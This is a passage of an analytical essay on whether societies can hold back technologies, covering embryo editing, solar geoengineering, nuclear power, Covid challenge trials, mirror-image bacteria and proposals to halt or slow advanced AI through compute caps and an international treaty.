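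The main safety problem is that CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and not others. Doctors can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so they may find the right edit in those cells and miss a harmful one elsewhere. The children might fall ill years later, when they might already have children of their own. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported that a newer method, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, did far less damage to chromosomes in human embryos. Egli said the work was nowhere near ready for a clinic, according to the newsletter *Human Possibilities*.

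So far, few people have lost much by going without embryo editing. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. They account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, according to a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders cited by Undark. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is much more common. The restraint has held in a market with few patients, so it is weak evidence that people would give up a technology that many want.

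That market could grow. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a cofounder of the biotech company Nucleostream, argued that germline editing is useful only for enhancement, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Many genes affect intelligence, each only slightly, so experts doubt that editing could raise it much. But companies can start an industry without a product that works, as long as parents believe it might.

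By late 2025 at least three American start-ups were interested in editing embryos. One was Manhattan Genomics, which cofounder Cathy Tie had first named Manhattan Project. "We want to be the company that does this in the light," Tie told NPR (2025). The company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and follow the law. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that by September Origin Genomics was testing its methods on cells and aimed to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Other companies have discussed working in Honduras or the United Arab Emirates, where they might avoid American rules.

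In May 2025 three groups representing scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy responded by calling for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) sets out their plan, which would deny funding and academic rewards to anyone who broke the moratorium and restrict access to equipment and materials. The groups' support is probably more dependable because a moratorium also serves their own interests. A scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in ordinary gene therapy, which treats patients without affecting their descendants.

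The groups expect the safety research to take much more than a decade. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that, with enough money, someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within one or two years. Nobody has announced another birth like those of 2018, but a clinic could keep one secret. In the *Roundtable Summary* (2025) from ISCT, an international society for cell and gene therapy, one speaker suspected that more gene-edited children already exist.

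### How much did people give up?

People have given up little by holding back from germline editing, but AI Impacts looked for cases where restraint meant giving up a lot. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, covers solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

| | Estimated value forgone | Who could have captured it? |
|---|---|---|
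| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Mostly the world as a whole; about $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Nuclear power | Billions or tens of billions of dollars, and thousands or tens of thousands of lives, a year in some countries | Partly power companies and their customers; partly everyone who breathes the air |
| Challenge trials for Covid vaccines | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives | Vaccine makers, perhaps billions of dollars |

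A technology's value to the world is a poor measure of how tempted anyone was to build it. Rick Korzekwa, who summarised the studies for AI Impacts in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), considers this the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. He writes that the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. Giving up $10 billion a year is a sacrifice for a government, but many governments waste that much without noticing.

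### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The usual proposal is for aircraft to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanoes do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, so a single large country could pay for it.

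For decades climate scientists avoided the subject of geoengineering, partly because they feared that a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo with a 2006 article. The number of papers on the subject rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. A taboo among a small group of scientists can be powerful, but one respected member may be able to end it.

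Opponents then concentrated on outdoor experiments. In 2011 a British research council postponed a test in which a balloon would have sprayed a little water, and the team cancelled it the next year. In 2021 environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people, objected to a Harvard balloon flight in Sweden that would not have released any particles, and the researchers called it off. Harvard ended the project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a trial that sprayed sea salt into the air to study how to brighten clouds.

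Private companies are harder to discourage. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without permission. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. In October 2025 Stardust, an American-Israeli company, announced that it had raised $60 million to develop reflective particles, which it hopes to sell to governments. Public funding has also begun. In 2025 a British agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor experiments.

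It is unclear how much the world is giving up by forgoing geoengineering. AI Impacts assumes that its risks are much smaller than those of continued warming, but many experts disagree. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* that more than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was very unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences. For example, it might shift rainfall. If governments used it for decades while emissions continued, then suddenly stopped using it, the warming it had masked would arrive within years. Countries would come to depend on it, and stopping would become more dangerous the longer they used it.

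Korzekwa points out that opponents of geoengineering experiments cite the lack of evidence that geoengineering is safe, but their opposition is one reason the evidence is lacking. In the worked example of waiting, research made the wait worthwhile, so blocking all research would remove most of the benefit. The opponents' best reply is that research produces companies, careers and working equipment, which make geoengineering more likely to be used. Stardust is some evidence for this. Researchers could still use small experiments to answer questions about chemistry without giving any company a product to sell.

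One country could begin geoengineering alone, whereas cutting emissions enough to stop warming requires many countries to act together. Restraint therefore depends on everyone who can afford geoengineering holding back, and their number will probably grow.

### Nuclear power

Italy had four nuclear power stations when the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986. A referendum the next year went against nuclear power, and all four had closed by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum, shortly after the Fukushima accident in Japan. In Germany, Angela Merkel's government responded to Fukushima by deciding to close every reactor, and the last three shut in April 2023.

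Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants has the best estimates of its effects. AI Impacts cites a study of the first half of the closures that found $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 additional deaths from air pollution. Germany saved about $0.2 billion a year by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents. The restraint was effective, but it was probably a mistake, because fear of harm led the government to choose a more harmful source of power.

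The American figures are less reliable. AI Impacts estimates that the United States would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year if it replaced coal with cheaper nuclear power for 20% of its electricity. But American coal stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010, when they produced 45% of the country's electricity. At that rate, replacing that much coal power would save about 6,000 lives a year. The financial saving would nearly disappear if nuclear power replaced natural gas instead of coal.

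American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. AI Impacts blames safety rules that grew stricter and often changed during construction, but cannot tell whether anyone intended the rules to stop new reactors. Slower growth in demand for electricity and high interest rates also discouraged power companies from building them. The United States is therefore a poorer test of restraint than Germany or Italy, where the public and politicians openly chose to stop.

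The high costs also lasted because companies got little practice. Most technologies become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time their total output doubles, so heavy use entrenches them. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, five doublings cut it by two-thirds. Lang (2017) found in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* that nuclear power's costs stopped following this pattern in the late 1960s and 1970s. Limits on use can therefore keep a technology expensive for decades.

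National decisions can also be reversed. Sweden voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power but still depends on it. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, the same year Italy's government proposed a law to bring reactors back. France relied heavily on nuclear power throughout, so other countries' decisions to give it up never came close to preventing the technology worldwide. Those decisions reduced the risk of accidents at home, which is what voters wanted. If a single reactor could have endangered the whole world, preventing that would have required France to stop too.

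### Infecting volunteers to test a vaccine

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, whereas in an ordinary trial they have to wait until enough people catch it naturally. Researchers have run challenge trials for malaria, cholera, influenza and other diseases, but cruel experiments on prisoners and disabled children gave the method a terrible reputation. Since 1974 American researchers have needed approval from review boards that can refuse unethical studies.

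During the Covid pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for challenge trials. The first trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that earlier trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives.

These numbers are probably far too high. They are calculated as if vaccinating people two months earlier would have removed two average months of the pandemic, but 430,000 Americans died of Covid in the year after vaccines became widely available. AI Impacts also compares death rates before and after vaccination, which gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives saved. It considers both figures underestimates, because vaccines arrived just after the worst months and people took fewer precautions afterwards.

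Even the two-month saving is doubtful. Preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months, by the fastest estimate that AI Impacts cites, and the trial itself takes another two. If researchers had started in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, they would have finished in November at the earliest, the same month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. To save time, researchers would have needed to prepare before the pandemic or take much greater risks with volunteers.

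Some doctors had another objection to the trials, that the likely benefits were too small to justify infecting anyone. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* quotes one of them, Angela Huttner, an infectious disease physician in Geneva. Covid was also so common that ordinary trials with 30,000–40,000 people could produce results quickly.

The case better illustrates how an institution can resist pressure. A company that got its vaccine to market two months earlier might have made billions, though Korzekwa doubts this because there would still have been demand two months later. Members of a review board would have got none of the money and little of the credit, but much of the blame if a volunteer had died. Such a board can hold back a technology that almost everyone else wants, but the same incentives make it likely to hold back good technologies too.

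### Forgotten successes and false ones

Matthijs Maas has collected "about 160 candidate cases" of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he warns that many need much more investigation. The cases include a bomb that Edward Teller proposed with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 200 times that of the largest bomb ever tested, and sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

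The survey certainly misses some cases, because people forget technologies that nobody built, and secret weapons often leave no public record. People who stop early leave the least evidence. If a scientist dropped a dangerous idea and told nobody, for example, historians can't count the case, even though the restraint was complete.

But many of the cases that Maas did find may not be examples of restraint. The United States spent about $1 billion on nuclear-powered aircraft before President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961. Critics worried about crashes, but shielding the crew from the reactor also made the aircraft very heavy, and missiles could reach the same targets. The United States also tested radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and lost interest mainly because they were not very useful. Maas also includes electric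 cars, which lost to petrol cars in the early 20th century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, though the weak batteries of the time are a more obvious explanation. Maas himself attributes only a few of the cases to genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

Nobody has measured what proportion of the survey's 160 cases are false or what proportion of genuine cases went unrecorded, so there is no reason to assume that the two errors cancel out. They would if only 40 of the cases were genuine and three others went unrecorded for each of those 40, but that would be a coincidence. Even the true total wouldn't show how often restraint works. Working that out would also require counting the technologies that people tried and failed to stop, which Maas did not set out to do.

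Historians could avoid some of these problems by using a list made before the outcomes were known, because they could not then choose examples with hindsight. *MIT Technology Review* has named ten breakthrough technologies every year for 25 years, and MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops* notes that some changed the world while others failed. Historians could go through all of the roughly 250 entries and find out why the failures happened. They would still miss the ideas that scientists kept to themselves.

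The two biases also affect different stages of development. Technologies in wide use leave plenty of records, and other countries' experience shows whether they worked, so cases like German nuclear power are easy to verify. Technologies that people stopped when they were only published ideas leave few records and no proof that they would have worked. The shortage of well-documented early successes is therefore weak evidence that stopping early fails, and equally weak evidence that many such successes exist.

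## Can mirror-image bacteria be prevented before the first one is made?

People who stop a technology early usually leave few records, but scientists are now trying publicly to stop mirror-image bacteria before anyone makes them. They have started earlier than the negotiators of the eight treaties, who all dealt with technologies that already existed.

### Why a mirror bacterium could be dangerous

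Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. The two forms contain the same atoms but fit other molecules differently, just as a left hand does not fit a right-hand glove. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each, with right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins.

A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of the molecules in an ordinary bacterium. Its parts would fit one another, so it should live and multiply much as an ordinary bacterium does. The danger is that people, animals and plants might all fail to fight off a mirror infection, because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. Many antibiotics might not work either. In soil and water, viruses and single-celled predators kill huge numbers of bacteria, but they might be unable to infect or digest mirror ones.

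Mirror bacteria might not starve, even though much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) explains that some nutrients have no handedness, and many ordinary bacteria can already live on them. Even slow-growing mirror bacteria could spread if nothing killed them. A technical report that scientists released in December 2024 called it "plausible" and "even likely" that sufficiently robust mirror bacteria could spread unchecked, according to The Debrief. A fragile laboratory strain, however, might die out by itself.

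Waiting for evidence of harm works only if people can respond before the point of no return. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for the American research institute RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that the first successful experiment might already be that point. A careful laboratory could destroy its first mirror bacteria before any escaped, but laboratories have accidents. Destroying the bacteria would also leave behind the knowledge needed to repeat the experiment, which could spread quickly, according to RAND's project page for the strategy (2026).

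### What exists so far

Chemists can already make mirror molecules, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. Drug developers want these molecules because the body breaks them down slowly and is less likely to react against them. *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks from these molecules as low and the risks from a self-copying organism as "extraordinarily high". Nobody has made such an organism, or even built an ordinary living cell from non-living parts.

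Estimates of how long it would take to make a mirror-image bacterium start at about ten years. Chemistry World reported that the scientists who issued the 2024 warning thought a mirror microbe was "at least a decade away". *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) both give a range of 10 to 30 years. Several of these figures come from the same group of scientists, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

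More money could lead to the first mirror-image bacterium sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that making one within a decade would require an effort like the Human Genome Project, which took about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce one sooner, perhaps with help from AI. A large government could afford either sum, but an ordinary laboratory could not come close.

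### How scientists gave up the goal

Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, in the journal *Science*, but the warning had little effect. In 2010 the geneticist George Church told *Wired* that mirror germs could not infect people, according to the essay *biological risk from the mirror world*. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

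By 2019, a funder was paying for work aimed at a finished organism, so the development of mirror life had started. Some researchers hoped that mirror cells could mass-produce mirror molecules, but chemists have since found better ways to make these molecules. Researchers were also drawn to the challenge. "You learn a lot by trying to do really hard things," the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak told Harvard Magazine for *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025).

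Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped in 2023 after learning about the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. In December 2024 she, Szostak, Church and 35 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria should not be made unless new evidence showed they were safe. Most of the scientists involved had initially doubted the danger. Their change of mind is better evidence of the danger than a warning from lifelong critics would be, because some of them gave up their own research goals.

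Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. Participants at a meeting in Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA fifty years earlier, signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly ruled out severe risks. Scientists also met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and at the University of Manchester. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and the UN advisory board called for clear limits on research well before anyone could make a mirror organism.

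Funders can do more than committees, because they can withhold money. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Cuéllar and colleagues point out that such refusals work only if most large funders join, because otherwise a researcher can get money elsewhere. The refusals seem to be working so far, since nobody is known to be trying to make a mirror organism.

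### The American funding ban

In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms". The ban appears in two footnotes to a policy on dangerous research with germs. Researchers or institutions that break the rules may lose their federal grants and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

The ban does not make mirror organisms illegal. A university that receives federal money must report dangerous privately funded work, but the government only encourages it to stop. A company without federal money does not have to report anything. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report from *Science*, adds that no government had yet banned mirror-life research by law.

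The policy is also vulnerable because most of it concerns other, more disputed research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A later administration that agreed could withdraw the whole policy, including the restriction on mirror life, even if nobody had objected to that part.

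### RAND's strategy

Kalra and colleagues consider two ways governments could wait before acting, and reject both. Governments could monitor the research and tighten the rules as danger approached, but there are few reliable warning signs. For example, a chemist who makes a longer mirror molecule may only want a better drug. Governments could also wait to respond until a mirror organism existed, but by then it might be too late to prevent the harm.

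Watching the research could still be useful. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many people think it is too early to act but don't know what would show that the time had come. She wants experts to agree on which signs to look for and who should look for them. This fits the strategy as long as governments introduce restrictions before the signs appear, and strengthen those restrictions if the signs do appear.

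One recommendation is that the United States commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are. A country can deter a rival from using an atomic bomb by building its own, but a mirror bacterium that spread through the environment would threaten the country that made it as well as its enemies. An American one would add a second danger without removing the first. A government that believes the warnings therefore does better by stopping, whatever its rivals do.

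Kalra and colleagues expect that some governments or scientists might go ahead with making mirror life because they reject the warnings, think they can control the risk, or imagine that they could use it as a controllable weapon. Suspicion could make such a weapon more attractive, so they recommend openness and warn American officials against statements that might start a competition. They want the United States to start by working with China on shared risk assessments and joint research, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the rivalry it was meant to avoid.

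The funding policy the government had adopted eleven days earlier makes some of that cooperation harder, because it bars federal money for life sciences research in countries of concern, including China. American and Chinese scientists can still meet and compare findings, but a federal grant could not pay a laboratory in Beijing to test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules.

### Why countermeasures are only a fallback

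Kalra and colleagues recommend some work on countermeasures, but only as "constrained contingencies". New antibiotics might save patients and perhaps livestock, but nobody could give them to every wild plant and animal. An effective treatment could also encourage someone considering mirror bacteria as a weapon, because it would seem to protect the attacker.

Countermeasures are also at an early stage. In November 2026, British researchers published the first proposal for a test to detect mirror life, according to Nield (2026) in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*. They would add fluorescent chemicals to a sample and measure which way the light it gives off twists. They have not run any tests yet, but they can begin with ordinary cells, so they do not need a mirror organism to develop the method.

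Inspectors could use a working detector to check whether a laboratory was keeping a promise, and health officials might use it to discover a release sooner. But earlier discovery prevents the harm only if people can still stop the bacteria from spreading.

### Where should research stop?

Almost everyone in the debate would allow mirror molecules, and most would forbid mirror bacteria. They disagree about the stages in between, and much of the dispute concerns the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. Some scientists want one as a tool for making drugs, and point out that it would be far from a living cell. Others think it would bring mirror life closer for little benefit.

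Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome. He could accept one if its makers never put it into an organism or a synthetic cell. That compromise would allow the medical uses, but it would work only if everyone who later obtained the ribosome followed the same restriction.

Sebastian Oehm, who cofounded a company that works on mirror proteins, argues that limits on research should leave a safety margin. "You don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome," he told BBC Science Focus, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. His advice deserves extra weight because too strict a line could hurt his business. The American funding ban appears to leave little margin, since it names only the creation of mirror organisms. The policy requires extra review for research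 that might lead to a dangerous result, but researchers first have to recognise that their work might do so.

Gérard Escher, an adviser to GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, prefers narrow limits to sweeping rules that try to anticipate every danger. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) points out that much of the recent campaign against mirror life has links to philanthropies concerned with human extinction, whose priorities may not be widely shared. Researchers also have interests, and Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some may defend work because it is their own, even if it would make mirror bacteria easier to create.

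Fady suggests starting with a moratorium on research that deliberately aims to create mirror life, and debating components later. Hardly anyone would lose from such a moratorium, but it would not stop researchers from making dangerous progress while pursuing something else.

Other rules could apply to what laboratories buy. *Mirror Life Threats*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, proposes that suppliers screen customers for certain materials and software, and that publishers help to enforce research limits. Governments could also let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but not anything close to a whole genome. Such a rule would restrict access to mirror genomes without requiring anyone to judge a customer's intentions.

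### Doubts about the danger

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks there is only weak evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems. Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Perrin also argues that several common antibiotics work regardless of handedness, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be much less dangerous than drug-resistant germs or new diseases from animals.

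The evidence on whether antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria is mixed. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggested that few existing ones would, but nobody has tested this on an actual mirror bacterium. How the immune system would respond is even less certain. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is paying researchers to test how immune cells react to mirror molecules, which they can do without making anything alive. Waiting is highly valuable because research like this can inform a later decision about whether to make mirror bacteria.

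Even if Perrin is right about human immune systems, mirror bacteria could still harm plants, or multiply in soil and water where few predators could eat them. The benefits of making them also look so small that even a low chance of disaster would be reason not to. Suppose a mirror bacterium would bring benefits worth $1 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. Making one would be a bad bet if the chance of disaster were above 0.01%. Perrin's doubts matter more in the dispute over components, where a ban could delay useful medicines.

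### What makes this case easier than most

Nobody buys mirror bacteria, and no company's survival depends on them. Adam Day of the United Nations University observed at the GESDA meeting that governments often pay serious attention to a technology only after markets have come to depend on it. With mirror bacteria, that dependence has barely begun. Scientists can also give up the bacteria and still make mirror-image molecules, an unusually good substitute because the molecules were the main practical reason for wanting the bacteria. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments had no such substitute and wanted to resume their work soon.

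But that pause had to last less than two years, and this one has to last as long as mirror bacteria remain dangerous. The UN advisory board expects progress on mirror components to make an organism cheaper and easier to create, which would increase the number of people able to try. Suppose ten laboratories were able to make one, and each independently had a 0.1% chance of making it in any year. The chance that at least one laboratory made it within ten years would be about 10%. With a hundred laboratories, the chance would be about 63%, even if each was just as cautious.

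## Could the development of more powerful AI still be halted or slowed?

Unlike mirror bacteria, advanced AI has paying customers, competing developers and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. It is too late to prevent the systems that people already use, but governments and companies could still prevent or delay superintelligence.

A halt would stop developers from training more capable systems until they had met some condition. A slowdown would let them continue, but with more time between systems. People could keep using existing AI in both cases. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of a slowdown among company leaders, opposes a halt.

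### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

Developers train an AI model by using computers to adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of these models.

AI chips are a choke point because so few companies can make them. According to Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the supply chain depends on ASML, a Dutch company that builds machines for printing circuits, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Their equipment is extremely expensive and hard to copy. Most of the chips go into large data centres, which use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide. Governments could therefore count chips as they leave the factory, follow them to the data centres and inspect how they are used.

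Algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run AI, can't be controlled the way chips can. A better algorithm gets the same performance from fewer chips, and its inventor can email it abroad. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so controls on computing also slow their work, but a small hidden project may still find an important improvement.

Chips also differ from the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors track. Physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, but nobody knows the minimum amount of computing for a dangerous AI, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for any given ability.

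### A treaty to halt development

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt that could last for decades. The institute is an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Its main rule would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

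| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

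To enforce it, governments would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the banned level after

*10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,*

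or about four years. They would need only about two weeks to reach 10²² operations, the level at which a developer needs approval. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore makes a banned training run very slow, but it would not stop a small developer from skipping the approval process.

Inspectors would also have to find the chips companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to search for them using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They reject voluntary registration because the American and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding chips. Tracking only new chips would not be enough either, because a hidden data centre full of old chips is just as dangerous even after factories have made millions of new ones.

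Once inspectors had found the chips, they would check whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking, which would allow fewer inspections and more uses of the chips.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that makes the treaty harder to verify. The second category would presumably include research on training a large model across many small, scattered clusters of chips. Developers could still work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

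Governments would punish violations with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. If that failed, they could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Carlsmith is more explicit, naming cyberattacks and military strikes. He also suggests that countries might build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each could stop the others if the agreement collapsed. This would make cheating less attractive but also give governments a new reason to start a war.

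A halt by one country would not delay more powerful AI for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to stop other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### How a computing cap wears away

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls 3-fold each year. If a model needs *N* times the computing that the cap allows, it fits under the cap after

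*t = ln N ÷ ln 3 years.*

For a model that needs 100 times the cap, the time is about 4.2 years. The table shows how the time depends on the pace of research. A partly successful ban on research might lead to the slower pace, and the faster one might occur if AI did much of the research.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Model needs 10 times the cap | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
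| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 9-fold | 1.0 year | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold reduction by itself. Another invention with that large an effect would shorten the cap's useful life by 1.8 years at once, perhaps without warning.

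Carlsmith cites the same research for an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, a model that needs 100 times the cap would fit under it after 2.8 to 7.8 years. The past trend may not hold during a halt, when researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year. To keep pace with a 3-fold yearly improvement, they would have to cut the banned level from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² in 4.2 years, and the limit of 16 unmonitored chips to one in 2.5 years. Eventually inspectors would need to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible, and would be wrong even if possible.

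### Checking a ban on research

A research ban that slowed algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year would extend the life of the cap in the example above from 4.2 years to 11.4. The treaty can last for decades only if the research ban works, and the ban is the hardest part to verify.

Scher and colleagues point out that few people can do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. To detect banned research, governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that developers of medium-sized models used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would show that somebody had been doing banned research. This check could catch a careless company, but it would miss a government that saved its discoveries for a secret project.

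Carlsmith expects that a determined government could enforce a ban on research into more powerful AI fairly well at home, as governments already do with research on chemical and biological weapons. Verifying that a rival is enforcing the ban is much harder. He compares the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, despite which the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme. He thinks the surveillance required for high confidence that nobody anywhere was doing the research would itself be frightening. Without that confidence, each government might secretly continue its research because it suspected the others of doing the same.

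He guesses that a large coalition could use controls on computing to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that a halt lasting decades could fail because algorithms are hard to police. The arithmetic is consistent with this, although how long the controls would work depends on how far above the cap systems become dangerous, which nobody knows.

Whether a few years would be enough depends on how people used them. Developers need to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Carlsmith would let AI systems do much of the research, since human experts are scarce and slow. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust. They think a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk but might also be too short.

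### What else could break the treaty

Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. The main controls apply to training, so they have to begin before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. If a model already existed that was dangerous to run or could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also need to control what people did with it.

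That condition may already be failing. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation. If he is right, a treaty adopted now would need stricter rules on the use of existing models than the treaty Scher and colleagues designed less than a year earlier.

The treaty also assumes that training powerful AI will continue to require enormous amounts of computing. Developers can already improve a model's answers by using more computing when it runs, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

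Another weakness of the treaty is that it leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI, which means a country that openly quit could start training almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more. Other countries would then have plenty of time to respond, but the world would lose most of the AI it now uses.

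They also acknowledge that governments do not yet want such a treaty, so they suggest starting with measures that build trust and make development more transparent, then adding restrictions as political support grows.

### How would a halt end?

Unlike the arms and environmental agreements that Finke surveyed, an AI agreement would need specific conditions for ending its limits, because many of the people who want a halt also want the benefits of safe AI later. Finke considers it most important that these conditions reflect the real danger, but he also judges them by whether members can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether similar agreements have used them successfully.

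A fixed end date for a halt is easy to verify but has no connection to the danger. Developers who expected the halt to expire could spend the last year preparing to race, and anyone with money at stake would know when to lobby. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might refuse to be bound by its opinion. Governments could instead ask the council to judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, but nobody yet knows which solutions would make AI safe.

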